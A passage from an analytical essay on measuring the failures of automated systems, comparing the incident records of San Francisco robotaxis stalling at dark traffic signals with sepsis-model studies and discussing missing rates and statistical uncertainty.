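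These remedies also have drawbacks. If cars ask for confirmation less often, they will cross more junctions relying on their own estimates, and some of those estimates will be wrong. Employing enough remote workers for a city-wide emergency means paying people who have little to do on most days, which is a premium in Huber's insurance sense. A car that waits after every minor bump will sometimes block a street unnecessarily.

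### Missing rates and missing comparisons

Incident records cannot show how often such failures happen, because a rate requires counts of both the failures and the occasions when one could have occurred. Dividing Waymo's 1,593 stops by its 7,000 crossings would not give this rate, because many of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but the filing gives 1,593 stops by a fleet of 829 cars. The city's figure of 42 incidents is probably too low, since its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. The city also says that it can be difficult to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut.

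The Cruise collision became known because it was severe. Koopman's account gives no count of the times a car pulled over after an impact and nobody was hurt. Even a complete count may leave a lot of uncertainty about rare events. If all 7,000 crossings at dark signals had been independent trials and had ended safely, the true collision rate could still be as high as one in 2,300 crossings at 95% confidence.

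The sepsis studies are stronger evidence on this point. They include every eligible patient, whether or not anything went wrong, so they can measure how often the model missed a case or raised a false alarm. They also compare two versions of the model on the same patients, which shows what changed when a hospital switched from one to the other. The San Francisco records contain no such comparison. Measuring the drawbacks of a more cautious Cruise car would require running it and the existing design in similar traffic, then recording the injuries each caused and how long each blocked the road.
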